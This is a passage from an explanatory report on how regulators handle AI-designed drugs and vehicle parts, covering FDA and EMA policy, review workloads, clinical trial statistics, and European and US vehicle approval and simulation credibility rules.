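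*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA has lost several of the people who led its work on AI, including its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. Their departures create uncertainty mostly about the agency's own AI tools. Its policy on sponsors' use of AI had not changed by July 2026, and Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that no change was likely. The drug centre's agenda lists 85 planned guidance documents, including a recent addition on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (RAPS, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

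### The European position

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, took a similar position in a September 2024 reflection paper. It considers AI in drug discovery low-risk from a regulator's point of view, because a model that performs badly there mainly hurts the sponsor. If the results become part of the evidence for review, however, the sponsor should follow the principles for non-clinical development. Unlike the FDA, the EMA includes discovery in its paper, but it asks so little at that stage that the practical difference for a company with a new molecule is small.

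The EMA also scales its scrutiny to two factors, the risk to patients and the impact on the regulatory decision, which roughly correspond to the FDA's consequence and influence. It is stricter about late-stage trials and does not accept models that keep learning during them, because the results would then come from several different models.

On 14 January 2026 the two agencies published ten common principles for AI in drug development. The law firm Ropes & Gray highlights human-centric values, data governance, and risk-based performance assessment of complete systems. Testing complete systems matters for the same reason as in the Drug A example, where the physician and the model decide together. But the principles are general and include no shared procedure for accepting a model, so a sponsor may still have to make its case to each agency separately.

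The Biotech Act proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 would require the EMA to issue non-binding guidance on AI throughout a medicine's life cycle. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects most AI systems in drug development to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which carries much heavier obligations.

### Has a flood of applications arrived?

The FDA's published figures cannot show how many AI-designed molecules it receives, because sponsors don't have to report how they designed them. The agency counted over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, and Fakhouri later put the total since 2016 at over 800, according to RAPS. But these submissions often use AI to choose trial participants or predict outcomes, and the drug itself may be conventional.

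Enough AI-designed molecules should still raise the total number of INDs. The drug centre received 1,960 in 2025, 1,210 commercial and 750 for research, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports over 3,000 and calls this "comparable with recent years". The smaller count excludes biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) and expanded access (unapproved drugs given to patients outside a trial), which probably explains most of the gap.

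New INDs are only part of the drug centre's work. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 15,124 INDs with some activity in 2025, nearly eight for every new one in the narrower count. Sponsors also sent the centre about 12,300 trial protocols, roughly 5% more than in 2024, and over 4,500 meeting requests.

The performance report gives a longer series for both the drug and biologics centres, by fiscal year (October to September). The totals below combine some of the report's categories.

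| Received by the FDA | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to market new molecular entities and biologics | 83 | 81 | 76 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
| Other new drug applications | 73 | 94 | 55 | 90 | 56 | 82 |
| Manufacturing changes that need prior approval | 1,168 | 1,243 | 1,155 | 1,275 | 1,411 | 1,667 |
| Requests for meetings | 4,686 | 4,563 | 4,388 | 4,432 | 4,936 | 5,187 |
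| Sponsors' responses to clinical holds | 261 | 275 | 344 | 282 | 288 | 239 |

The FDA received slightly fewer applications for the most novel products in 2025 than in 2020. The clearest growth was in manufacturing changes to drugs already on the market, with a third more than the average for the previous five years. Meeting requests rose by 11% between 2020 and 2025, but all of that growth came from two meeting types that the FDA introduced in 2023. Requests for the older types fell by about 13%. Requests for INTERACT, a new type that gives sponsors advice at a very early stage, rose from 115 in 2023 to 217 in 2025. That might be an early sign of more unusual products, or sponsors may have been learning that the option existed.

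The number of responses to clinical holds was the lowest in six years. This is mild evidence against a wave of weak INDs, which would probably have led to more holds and therefore more responses. The evidence is only mild because some sponsors abandon a drug after a hold and never respond.

Through the end of 2025, these totals showed no surge in AI-designed molecules. A few dozen would be hard to notice among 1,210 commercial INDs, especially if companies developed them in place of conventional molecules rather than in addition to them. Before filing, a sponsor has to pay for toxicity studies and a manufacturing process, and AI has lowered those costs much less than the cost of generating a structure. Any surge would appear even later in marketing applications, because a molecule that entered its first human trial in 2025 would probably not reach that stage until the 2030s.

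If a surge does reach that stage, the FDA will need many more staff. An application for a new molecular entity or biologic takes the agency an average of 7,849 staff hours, or about 3.8 years of full-time work for one person. If the number of these applications doubled from the 75 in 2025, the FDA would need about 280 more full-time staff, assuming the hours per application stayed the same.

### Staff losses and missed deadlines

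The FDA has recently had trouble filling much smaller numbers of posts. Drug companies pay user fees that help fund reviews, and in return the agency agrees to deadlines and hiring targets. It hired 100 people under this agreement in fiscal 2024 and 24 in fiscal 2025, while vacancies among the agreed posts rose from 38 to 58. The FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* show that by the end of December 2025 it had filled 17 of the 44 posts in its fiscal 2025 target and none of the 15 for fiscal 2026.

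These posts are a small part of the workforce. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, but said it would spare drug reviewers. Other staff took early retirement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that by November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with.

The performance report shows a much smaller loss in the office that reviews new drugs. Its work under the user-fee programme came to about 1,334 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 and 1,313 in fiscal 2025, a drop of under 2%. These figures measure the amount of labour, so they would not show the experience lost when a new recruit replaces a senior toxicologist. They also don't show the work that reviewers take on when support staff leave.

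The FDA met most of its review deadlines through September 2025. It aims to decide on at least 90% of applications for new molecular entities or biologics within ten months of accepting them for review, or six months for priority drugs. It met all ten of its review goals for submissions from fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025 it was meeting eight out of ten, and was missing the other two because of one late decision in each, in categories with only six or seven decisions due so far. In calendar 2025, its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs, 44 of them by their goal dates.

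These results are too early to show the full effect of the departures. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had decided only 4 of the 30 standard applications it received that year for new molecular entities and biologics. The reviews most exposed to the staff losses were still in progress.

The FDA was already behind on meetings before the cuts. It scheduled 80% of Type B meetings, a common type that includes pre-IND meetings, on time in fiscal 2024 and 83% in fiscal 2025, against a goal of 90%. Over the same period, the share of written responses to Type B requests sent on time fell from 89% to 85%. The AI guidance depends on early discussion, so it directs sponsors with AI evidence to one of the slower parts of the system.

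Losing staff lengthens a queue just as extra submissions do, so someone who looked only at the delay could easily blame AI for the effect of staff losses. In the earlier example of an office that receives 95 submissions a year, a 4% loss of capacity would raise the average wait from 73 days to a year.

Judging by the FDA's figures, staffing is the more likely cause of any recent slowdown. Novel applications were flat and INDs were at their usual level, while hiring collapsed and experienced people left. Money was not the immediate obstacle, since the fee formula adjusts for workload and the FDA ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent fees. Staffing may not explain everything, because volume grew somewhat, mainly in manufacturing changes and protocols. But AI-designed molecules are unlikely to have caused the manufacturing changes.

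The agency also has a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which is meant to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for companies whose products serve national health priorities. The programme's first action helped bring back an extended-release form of Augmentin, a long-established antibiotic. Faster procedures could save work, but if the gain comes from putting more reviewers on the chosen drugs, other applications will wait longer.

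### Approving a platform once

Regulators could also handle more molecules by checking only once the features that those molecules share. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to designate a platform technology, such as a delivery system that several drugs share. A later application can then rely on some data from an earlier one. To qualify, the technology must already be part of an approved drug, and early evidence must show that other drugs could use it without harm to their quality, manufacturing or safety.

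An AI design system doesn't fit this definition well. The law describes a technology that is essential to a drug's structure or function and works across drugs with common structural elements. A viral vector that carries genes into cells meets that description. Software that designs both a kinase inhibitor and an antibiotic probably does not, because the finished molecules may have nothing in common except the software that designed them. The FDA also has not yet fully approved an AI-designed drug for later ones to build on.

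The AI2ET framework is a proposal to go further and assess the AI platform itself instead of each product separately. If one system produces hundreds of candidates, regulators could inspect its training data, software controls and record-keeping once instead of repeating that work for every molecule.

A good design process doesn't guarantee a safe molecule. Trovafloxacin and levofloxacin are antibiotics from the same chemical family. Doctors still prescribe levofloxacin widely, but the FDA restricted trovafloxacin in 1999 after cases of liver failure. An AI platform would need a very long record of safe molecules before that record could replace toxicity tests. Even ten safe molecules out of ten would be weak evidence that the next one is safe, and the platform would have to build a new record after a major update to its model.

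Even a physical platform can lose its designation quickly. In June 2025 the FDA granted one to a viral vector that Sarepta Therapeutics uses in its gene therapies. It revoked the designation the following month, after three patients who had received therapies based on the vector died of acute liver failure. The agency concluded that the evidence no longer showed that other products could use the vector without an adverse effect on safety. Products that share a platform can rely on the same review, so any hazard the review missed can affect all of them.

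One-time assessment works better for a tool with a narrow task. The EMA qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025 and the FDA did so in December 2025. This AI system helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease, and drug developers can now use it for that purpose without proving its value again in each trial. The tool has a fixed version and one context of use, and a pathologist still reviews its scores. A molecule generator has a much broader task, and its developers will usually want to keep changing it.

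## Clinical trials as the slowest check on AI-designed drugs

Even if the FDA decided every application the day it arrived, clinical trials would still keep new drugs from reaching patients for years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug spends an average of 10.8 years in phases 1 to 3, with less than a 5% chance of getting through all of them. The 30-day wait after an investigational new drug (IND) application is less than 1% as long. So far, AI has saved time mainly before the trials, when chemists choose and make the molecule.

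### Laboratory work before the trials

Computers can score molecules quickly. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a project that docked 138 million molecules against one protein in about 44,000 core-hours, or less than two days on a thousand processor cores. More accurate calculations of binding strength can take tens of hours on a graphics processor for each pair of molecules, so teams reserve them for the most promising candidates.

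Chemists then have to make the molecules and run assays, laboratory tests of properties such as binding and toxicity to cells. They made about 350 compounds before settling on DSP-1181, an AI-designed candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. Such projects typically need several thousand. The work took just under a year, or roughly one compound a day. At that pace, making one in 10,000 of the 138 million docked molecules would take nearly 40 years.

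One project is weak evidence, and its developers presumably supplied the count. If the saving is typical, it reduces laboratories' workload only if companies start fewer than ten times as many projects. Laboratories can also hire more chemists, buy robots and test many compounds at once, but clinical trials are harder to speed up.

### What each trial phase establishes

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate and how quickly their bodies clear it. They start with a low dose and watch for reactions before giving the next group more. Phase 2 is normally the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and researchers also use it to choose a dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough patients to measure the benefit and detect the more common harms. The costs below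 are averages from Santoro (2026) on the economics site ProMarket, and the other figures are typical ranges.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | $4 million |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | $13 million |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | $20 million, often far more |

Recruitment takes up much of this time, and the number of patients depends on how much they vary. To compare a drug with a placebo on a measurement such as lung capacity, a trial needs about

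*n* ≈ 21σ²/δ²

patients in each group. Here δ is the true average difference between drug and placebo, and σ is the standard deviation of the results within a group. The factor of 21 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. Halving the drug's effect quadruples the number of patients. Better design could therefore shorten recruitment by producing drugs with larger effects, but designing the same drug faster would not.

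The length of follow-up depends on the disease. In a phase 3 trial of daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that the FDA approved in August 2026, patients on the drug lived a median of 13.2 months, against 6.6 months in the comparison group, so a large difference appeared fairly soon. Researchers can judge a psoriasis drug after about 16 weeks. Lung scarring progresses more slowly, and recent phase 3 trials have followed patients for 52 weeks.

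Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial of ordinary size and length. By the same formula as for random checks, researchers must treat 2,995 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. A harm that takes a year of treatment to develop won't appear in a twelve-week trial, however many people take part.

### Rentosertib in phase 2 and phase 3

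The trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for lung scarring, shows how little a small trial can settle. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 patients to 30 mg once a day, 18 to 30 mg twice a day, 18 to 60 mg once a day and 17 to placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. The main outcome was the share of patients with at least one adverse event over 12 weeks, which was 72%, 83%, 83% and 71% respectively.

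The result that drew attention was a secondary outcome, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

The difference is about 119 ml in the drug's favour. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts its 95% interval at slightly below zero to about 245 ml, so chance could just about explain it. Picking the best result among three doses also tends to overstate the drug's effect. The same intervals imply that σ was about 180 ml. A trial would therefore need about 48 patients per group to reliably detect a true benefit of 119 ml, and about 190 per group to detect one of 60 ml.

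Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, announced in September that it had dosed the first phase 3 patient. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports that the company expects to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. If each centre enrols one patient every two months, recruitment will take about 14 months and the last patient will finish in late 2028. This trial alone would then take longer than the 18 months the team took to get from target to molecule.

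*ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a rival drug, in which Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant in about 1,255 people with the same disease. Patients on 60 mg twice a day did significantly better than those on placebo. The 120 mg dose also slowed the decline, but the result was not statistically significant. Since groups of around 400 left the effect of the higher dose unclear, groups of 18 are weak evidence about which dose of rentosertib to use. Rentosertib is probably further from approval in the United States, where *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a separate phase 2a trial planned for 60 people.

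### Is zasocitinib an AI-designed drug?

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has started a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. Takeda's evidence covers nearly 3,000 patients. In a head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, an approved drug from Bristol Myers Squibb.

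Whether zasocitinib would be the first AI-designed drug to be approved depends on how much credit goes to the physics-based simulation behind it. The AI drug pipeline tracker counts it as a candidate, while IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, attributes it to the simulation. In practice machine learning and simulation overlap, so a drug can be the product of both. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of 10,000 related compounds in which machine learning chose the molecules worth a full physical simulation. Simulating about 6% of the compounds was enough to find roughly three-quarters of the best 100.

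A drug's target matters more than its "AI-designed" label in judging what a trial shows about AI. Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, as Sotyktu does, so Takeda had good reason to expect that blocking it would help people with psoriasis. Approval would mostly show that computation can produce a better molecule for a proven target. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial also tests the AI's choice of target.

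### Success rates and what they leave out

The most widely cited success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which covered 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in that analysis, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2 (40%). Historically, 40–65% of drugs have passed phase 1 and about 40% have passed phase 2.

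With so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 68% to 97% for phase 1 and 12% to 74% for phase 2. The phase 1 result is probably better than the historical rate, if the drugs are comparable. The phase 2 result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs doing much better or much worse than others.

There are good reasons to doubt that the drugs are comparable. The 75 compounds include vaccines, existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and drugs for which AI found only the target. An existing drug may already have passed safety tests in people, so its success in phase 1 is weak evidence of how well AI designs molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes come from company disclosures rather than independent registries. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer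 Drug Discovery*, argue that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely. A fairer comparison would pair each AI-designed drug with a conventional drug that acts on the same target.

Whether a drug succeeded in phase 1 depends on how success is defined. DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile in phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but its developers dropped it. An analyst would record it as a success when counting safety results but as a failure when counting drugs that move on to phase 2.

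### Safe molecules and wrong targets

Santoro explains the gap between the phases by distinguishing two ways a drug can fail. The molecule may be bad, for instance because the body can't tolerate it, or the biological idea may be wrong, so that blocking the chosen protein doesn't change the disease. Phase 1 mainly exposes the first kind of failure, while phase 2 also exposes the second. Molecules follow fairly well-known physical rules, and there is a lot of data on them. The causes of most diseases are much less well understood, so AI has less to learn from.

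Recursion's REC-994 fits this explanation. The company tested it against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the drug was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. Recursion dropped it in 2025.

Other failures are harder to classify. An ALS drug candidate that Verge Genomics identified with AI never got past phase 1, according to PharmaVoice. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that Exscientia gave up on a cancer drug during a phase 1/2 trial and that a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI fell short in a trial the same year. In Exscientia's case, a competitor's data had suggested that the approach had limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. That suggests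 the problem was the drug's target, but companies also stop projects to save money or because a rival is ahead.

Suppose 100 candidates enter phase 1. The table compares a higher phase 1 success rate with a higher phase 2 rate, using Santoro's average costs.

| Success rates in phases 1 and 2 | Enter phase 2 | Pass phase 2 | Cost of both phases per drug that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 50 | 20 | $53 million |
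| 87.5% and 40% | 88 | 35 | $44 million |
| 50% and 60% | 50 | 30 | $35 million |

Better molecules alone raise the number of drugs that pass phase 2 from 20 to 35, in line with Boston Consulting Group's estimate, which Santoro quotes, that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. But better molecules also require 75% more phase 2 trials. If companies have the money and patients for only 50 phase 2 trials, 20 drugs still pass, and the only benefit is that companies need fewer phase 1 trials to find 50 candidates. Choosing better targets, as in the last row, produces more successes from the same number of phase 2 trials.

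### Smaller trials, faster trials or more trials

Epstein and Niazi, in their Petrie-Flom Center essay, want the FDA to identify the uncertainty that each major evidence requirement is meant to resolve, and to accept a validated model or a smaller study instead if it can resolve that uncertainty. With biosimilars, for example, laboratory comparison with the original product can sometimes give reviewers nearly all the information that a new efficacy trial would. They would still require a full trial for an Alzheimer's drug with an untested mechanism.

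By this standard, zasocitinib needs less evidence that its target is the right one than rentosertib does. It may still need as much safety evidence, because two drugs with the same target can harm the body in different ways. The proposal also works best for uncertainties that someone has thought of. Large trials sometimes reveal harms that nobody anticipated, and a regulator who drops a trial because it addresses no listed question could miss them.

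The US health department has concentrated on speed. In July 2026 it announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to modernise early-trial rules and help more patients take part, partly in response to competition from China and Australia. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that sells AI for clinical trials, calls the plan a step in the right direction but warns that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". He told Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, that sponsors often design their trials badly. Starting sooner doesn't fix a trial with the wrong dose or too few patients. Adding hospitals and making enrolment easier is still the least risky of the remedies, because in a well-designed trial it would shorten recruitment without weakening the evidence.

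Epstein and Niazi also expect sponsors to use fast discovery as an argument for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional efficacy trial at all. By the sample-size formula, smaller trials could miss more working drugs or pass more that don't work. Suppose 100 drugs reach a final trial, 40 of them work, and each working drug improves lung capacity by 60 ml. With 190 patients per group, the trials detect 36 of the 40 and pass one or two of the 60 that don't work. With 48 per group, they detect only about 15 of the 40. The regulator could lower the statistical standard until the small trials again passed 36 working drugs, but about 22 drugs that don't work would also pass, making up nearly four in ten approvals.

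### Real-time data and AI in early trials

In 2026 the FDA began two tests of real-time trial reporting that bear on this dispute. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a phase 2 lymphoma trial by AstraZeneca and a phase 1b lung cancer trial by Amgen that report safety signals and agreed outcomes to the agency as they occur. Sponsors normally collect, analyse and package their data at the end of each phase, a process that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, called tedious. By late April the agency had received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial.

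Any time saved would come mostly from shorter gaps between phases, since closer monitoring does not make tumours respond faster. Reviewers could also spot a dangerous reaction sooner. However, repeatedly testing incoming results raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test an ineffective drug at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one positive result is about 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19%. Sponsors can correct for this by fixing the outcomes and stopping rules in advance. Makary described the outcomes as "pre-agreed-upon".

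Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, raised a larger change at the launch: "Can we make a decision based on less information?" He suggested that the agency sometimes doesn't need all the data it receives. Using less data could lead to the selective evidence that Epstein and Niazi favour or to the weaker proof that they fear, depending on whether anyone checks that the discarded data were unnecessary.

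A planned second pilot could provide such a check. The FDA asked for comments on how AI might help with safety monitoring, dose selection and early decisions on whether to proceed with a trial, and planned to choose the pilot's participants in August 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, lists possible measures of success, including speed, decision quality, participant safety and comparative evaluation. Speed will be the easiest to measure, but a wrong decision to continue may not become apparent until phase 2 or 3, years after the pilot's time savings are reported.

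The FDA could get an earlier answer by giving reviewers only the early signals from finished trials, asking them to decide whether to approve each drug, and comparing their decisions with what the full data showed. If the decisions rarely conflicted with the full data, the FDA would have a good case for asking sponsors for less data.

### Monitoring after approval

Some harms will appear only after approval, whatever the FDA requires beforehand. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Innovation* lists limited patient diversity, strict entry criteria and short follow-up among the weaknesses of trials. Trials are also too small to detect rare side effects reliably. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, there is only about a 26% chance that at least one case will occur in a programme that treats 3,000 people.

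After approval, companies must pass on reports of suspected side effects to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them directly. Researchers also search insurance claims and medical records for unusual patterns. The FDA can then add a warning, require another study or restrict the drug, as it did with trovafloxacin. For some serious diseases, the agency already approves drugs on early markers of benefit and requires a confirmatory trial afterwards, so part of the checking happens while patients are using the drug.

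These methods can cover far more people than a trial, but they are worse at establishing cause. Liver toxicity was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment in rentosertib's phase 2a trial. Nintedanib and pirfenidone, the standard drugs for the same disease, can also damage the liver. If rentosertib reaches the market and a patient who takes it with nintedanib develops liver failure, the doctor may have no way to tell which drug caused it. In a randomised trial, researchers could compare the rate of liver failure in patients taking both drugs with the rate in patients taking nintedanib and a placebo.

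## Vehicle approval and the checking of crash simulations

A car crash lasts a fraction of a second, so vehicle regulators don't face the years of waiting that slow drug trials, but they must account for many combinations of car and occupant. One model may come with several engines, bodies and seats and carry people of all sizes, and every full crash test destroys a car. European and American regulators use different methods to avoid testing every combination. In Europe, regulators and the organisation that publishes crash ratings have also begun to accept simulations in place of some physical tests, so someone now has to check the simulations.

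### One approval for a whole type

Type approval saves work by treating many slightly different vehicles as one type, which can include several variants and versions as long as they share the features that matter for the requirement. For automated driving, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) counts vehicles as one type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the driving system or the vehicle features that strongly influence its performance. Using a different set of cameras would probably create a new type, unlike changing the seat fabric.

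The technical service (the testing laboratory) then needs only a few vehicles. EU law normally requires a representative vehicle, but it lets the maker and the authority agree to test a worst case instead, which combines the features least favourable to passing. For a braking test, that might be the heaviest version. If it passes, the authority accepts the rest of the type. A model with four engine options, three body styles, two seat options and five wheel sizes has 120 combinations, and testing one well-chosen vehicle can cover all of them.

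Testing only the worst-case vehicle works if engineers know which vehicle that is. Mass is a good guide for brakes. It is less reliable for crashes, because a heavy car has more energy to absorb but a light one with a stiff front may stop its occupants more abruptly. Engineers choose partly from experience with similar structures, and an AI-generated structure may not behave like them. They may also use simulation to choose, but if it models the new part badly, they could pick an easy case and learn little from the physical test.

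Vehicle makers choose and pay their technical services, which compete for the work. Their capacity can probably grow with demand more easily than a government agency's, but a strict service may lose customers. For some requirements, a maker can act as its own technical service. An annex in EU Monitor's outline of the main EU regulation lists these requirements.

Before granting approval, the authority checks that the maker can ensure conformity of production, meaning that every vehicle built matches the approved type. After approval, the authority audits the factory's controls, and the maker tests samples from the line. Authorities exchange approvals through a database under a 1958 UN agreement. It held about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to a November 2026 report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The world's factories build roughly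 90 million vehicles a year, so nearly all checking of individual vehicles has to happen in the factories.

Countries in the 1958 agreement also recognise each other's approvals, which saves repeat tests but lets one authority's mistake spread to all the others. Cyber security approvals have some protection against this, because an authority must upload its file at least 14 days before it grants a first approval so that other authorities can comment.

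A maker that knows the approval test in advance can also design for it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Conformity of production checks could not have caught this, because every car matched the approved type, including its software. An optimiser can also tailor a design to the test, without anyone intending to cheat, if the approval test is the only load its user gives it.

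### Self-certification and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a new part does not wait for a regulator's approval. As more AI-designed parts reach the market, NHTSA, the road safety agency, spot-checks a smaller share of them.

The main safeguard is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners, generally within 60 days, and fix the fault for free. NHTSA also looks for patterns in complaints and in the injury and warranty data that manufacturers send it. If a manufacturer refuses to act, the agency can investigate and order a recall.

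A large fleet exposes faults that no realistic test programme would find. If a part fails in 1 car in 50,000 each year, a million cars will have about 20 failures a year, while 100 crash tests would almost certainly have none. But the fleet's failures happen to people on the road. The worst case so far is Takata's airbag inflators, whose propellant degraded over years of heat and humidity until some inflators burst and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers. Makers have recalled about 67 million inflators in the United States, where they killed more than two dozen people. Cars with these inflators also had European type approvals, because neither the US nor the European tests before sale covered a decade of humidity.

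Takata supplied airbag inflators to much of the industry, so the recall was enormous, but investigators also had many failures to compare. If AI makes it cheap to design a different bracket for every model, each faulty design will affect fewer cars, and investigators will take longer to notice the fault among the complaints.

### An AI-designed bracket under each system

Some AI-designed car parts have reached production, at least if "AI" includes older optimisation methods. In 2018 BMW began selling the i8 Roadster, whose folding roof contains a 3D-printed metal bracket that engineers shaped by topology optimisation. The bracket does little in a crash. The same year, General Motors and the software company Autodesk showed a more ambitious proof of concept. They used generative design software to create a single-piece seat bracket that replaced eight parts and was 40% lighter and 20% stronger.

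In Europe, a seat that used a bracket like GM's and also carried the seat-belt anchorages would have to pass a strength test under UN Regulation No. 14. The tester pulls on the lap and shoulder parts of the belt at once, each with about 13.5 kilonewtons (the weight of 1.4 tonnes), and adds a force of 20 times the seat's weight. The anchorages must hold, and the tester would not need to know that software had designed the bracket. To put the bracket in a car that already had approval, the maker would apply for an extension, and the authority would decide whether the change needed a new test.

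The American standard requires nearly the same pull, held for ten seconds. The maker would test the seat or calculate its strength, certify the car, and start selling it, and NHTSA might never test that model.

In both systems, passing the test could be weaker evidence of safety for an optimised bracket than for a conventional one. A conventional bracket usually has some spare strength in directions that nobody specified. An optimiser given only the pull used in the official test would remove that spare strength, leaving a bracket that may be weaker in an oblique crash or after ten years of vibration and rust. Conformity of production would then ensure that every car had the same weakness. A careful maker would give the software a much longer list of loads and run its own durability tests, and product liability gives makers good reason to do so.

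Neither system has to deal with the thousands of candidates that the maker's software rejected. The number of approvals could still rise if easier redesign leads makers to change parts or launch models more often. Each relevant change requires another application in Europe but only another certification by the maker in the United States. dSPACE, a company that sells simulation tools for vehicle approval, writes that some Chinese makers report developing a completely new vehicle in 18 months. Even if this is typical, it doesn't show that approval has become slower, and AI-designed parts are only one possible reason for the shorter development times.

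### Where simulation can replace a test

For more than a decade, EU law has allowed manufacturers to replace some physical tests with simulations. *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods by a Manufacturer* (2020), an annex to the main type-approval regulation, lists what they can test this way, including mirrors, door latches, interior fittings, the strength of a bus's superstructure, and the rear guards that stop a car from sliding under a lorry.

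The permission often covers only part of a rule. For steps and running boards, *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods by a Manufacturer* accepts simulation of dimensions. For rear guards, it also accepts simulation of resistance to forces, and for door latches, it accepts virtual tests of tensile strength and resistance to acceleration. The manufacturer must supply a mathematical model whose complexity suits the structure and the requirement, and must compare the model's results with those of a physical test.

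Most of these concern geometry or strength under a simple load. Frontal and side crash tests with dummies are not on the list. They're harder to simulate because metal folds, airbags inflate and a dummy strikes several surfaces within a tenth of a second.

More recent permissions concern driver assistance and automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024) records an adopted amendment that lets manufacturers use virtual tests instead of physical ones for automatic emergency braking. The UN regulation on systems that help a driver steer and control speed, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of simulation tools, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles have an annex with almost the same title.

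The simulation requirements in these rules concern the tool rather than the driving system, so they could apply equally well to a program that predicts how a bracket or body structure fails.

### What a credibility assessment requires

Under the European Commission's regulation, the assessor first considers how badly people could be hurt if a wrong simulation result led to an unsafe product, and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Based on these factors, some models need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between. The FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence uses much the same two factors.

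For a full assessment, the maker describes the whole chain of simulation tools, what it will use them for, and their assumptions and known limits. It documents the data behind the model and how it adjusted the model to fit those data. It also has to show that its staff are trained to validate and use the tools, since even a good model can give misleading results when someone applies it outside its range.

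Engineers use "verification" in a narrower sense here, to mean checking that a simulation program solves its equations correctly. The maker compares results with exact solutions where these exist, estimates the errors from rounding and from dividing time and space into small steps, and searches for inputs that make the simulation unstable. The maker also varies the inputs to find which affect the result most. Validation then compares the simulation with the real world, for example by checking whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment and follows the same path as a real one on a test track.

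In the last part, the maker estimates the uncertainty in the result by considering how wrong the inputs, the model's parameters and its basic structure might be, and how far these errors could shift the result. If a simulated car stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian but the uncertainty is 1.5 metres, the maker cannot count that as a safe stop and would need a larger margin or a better model.

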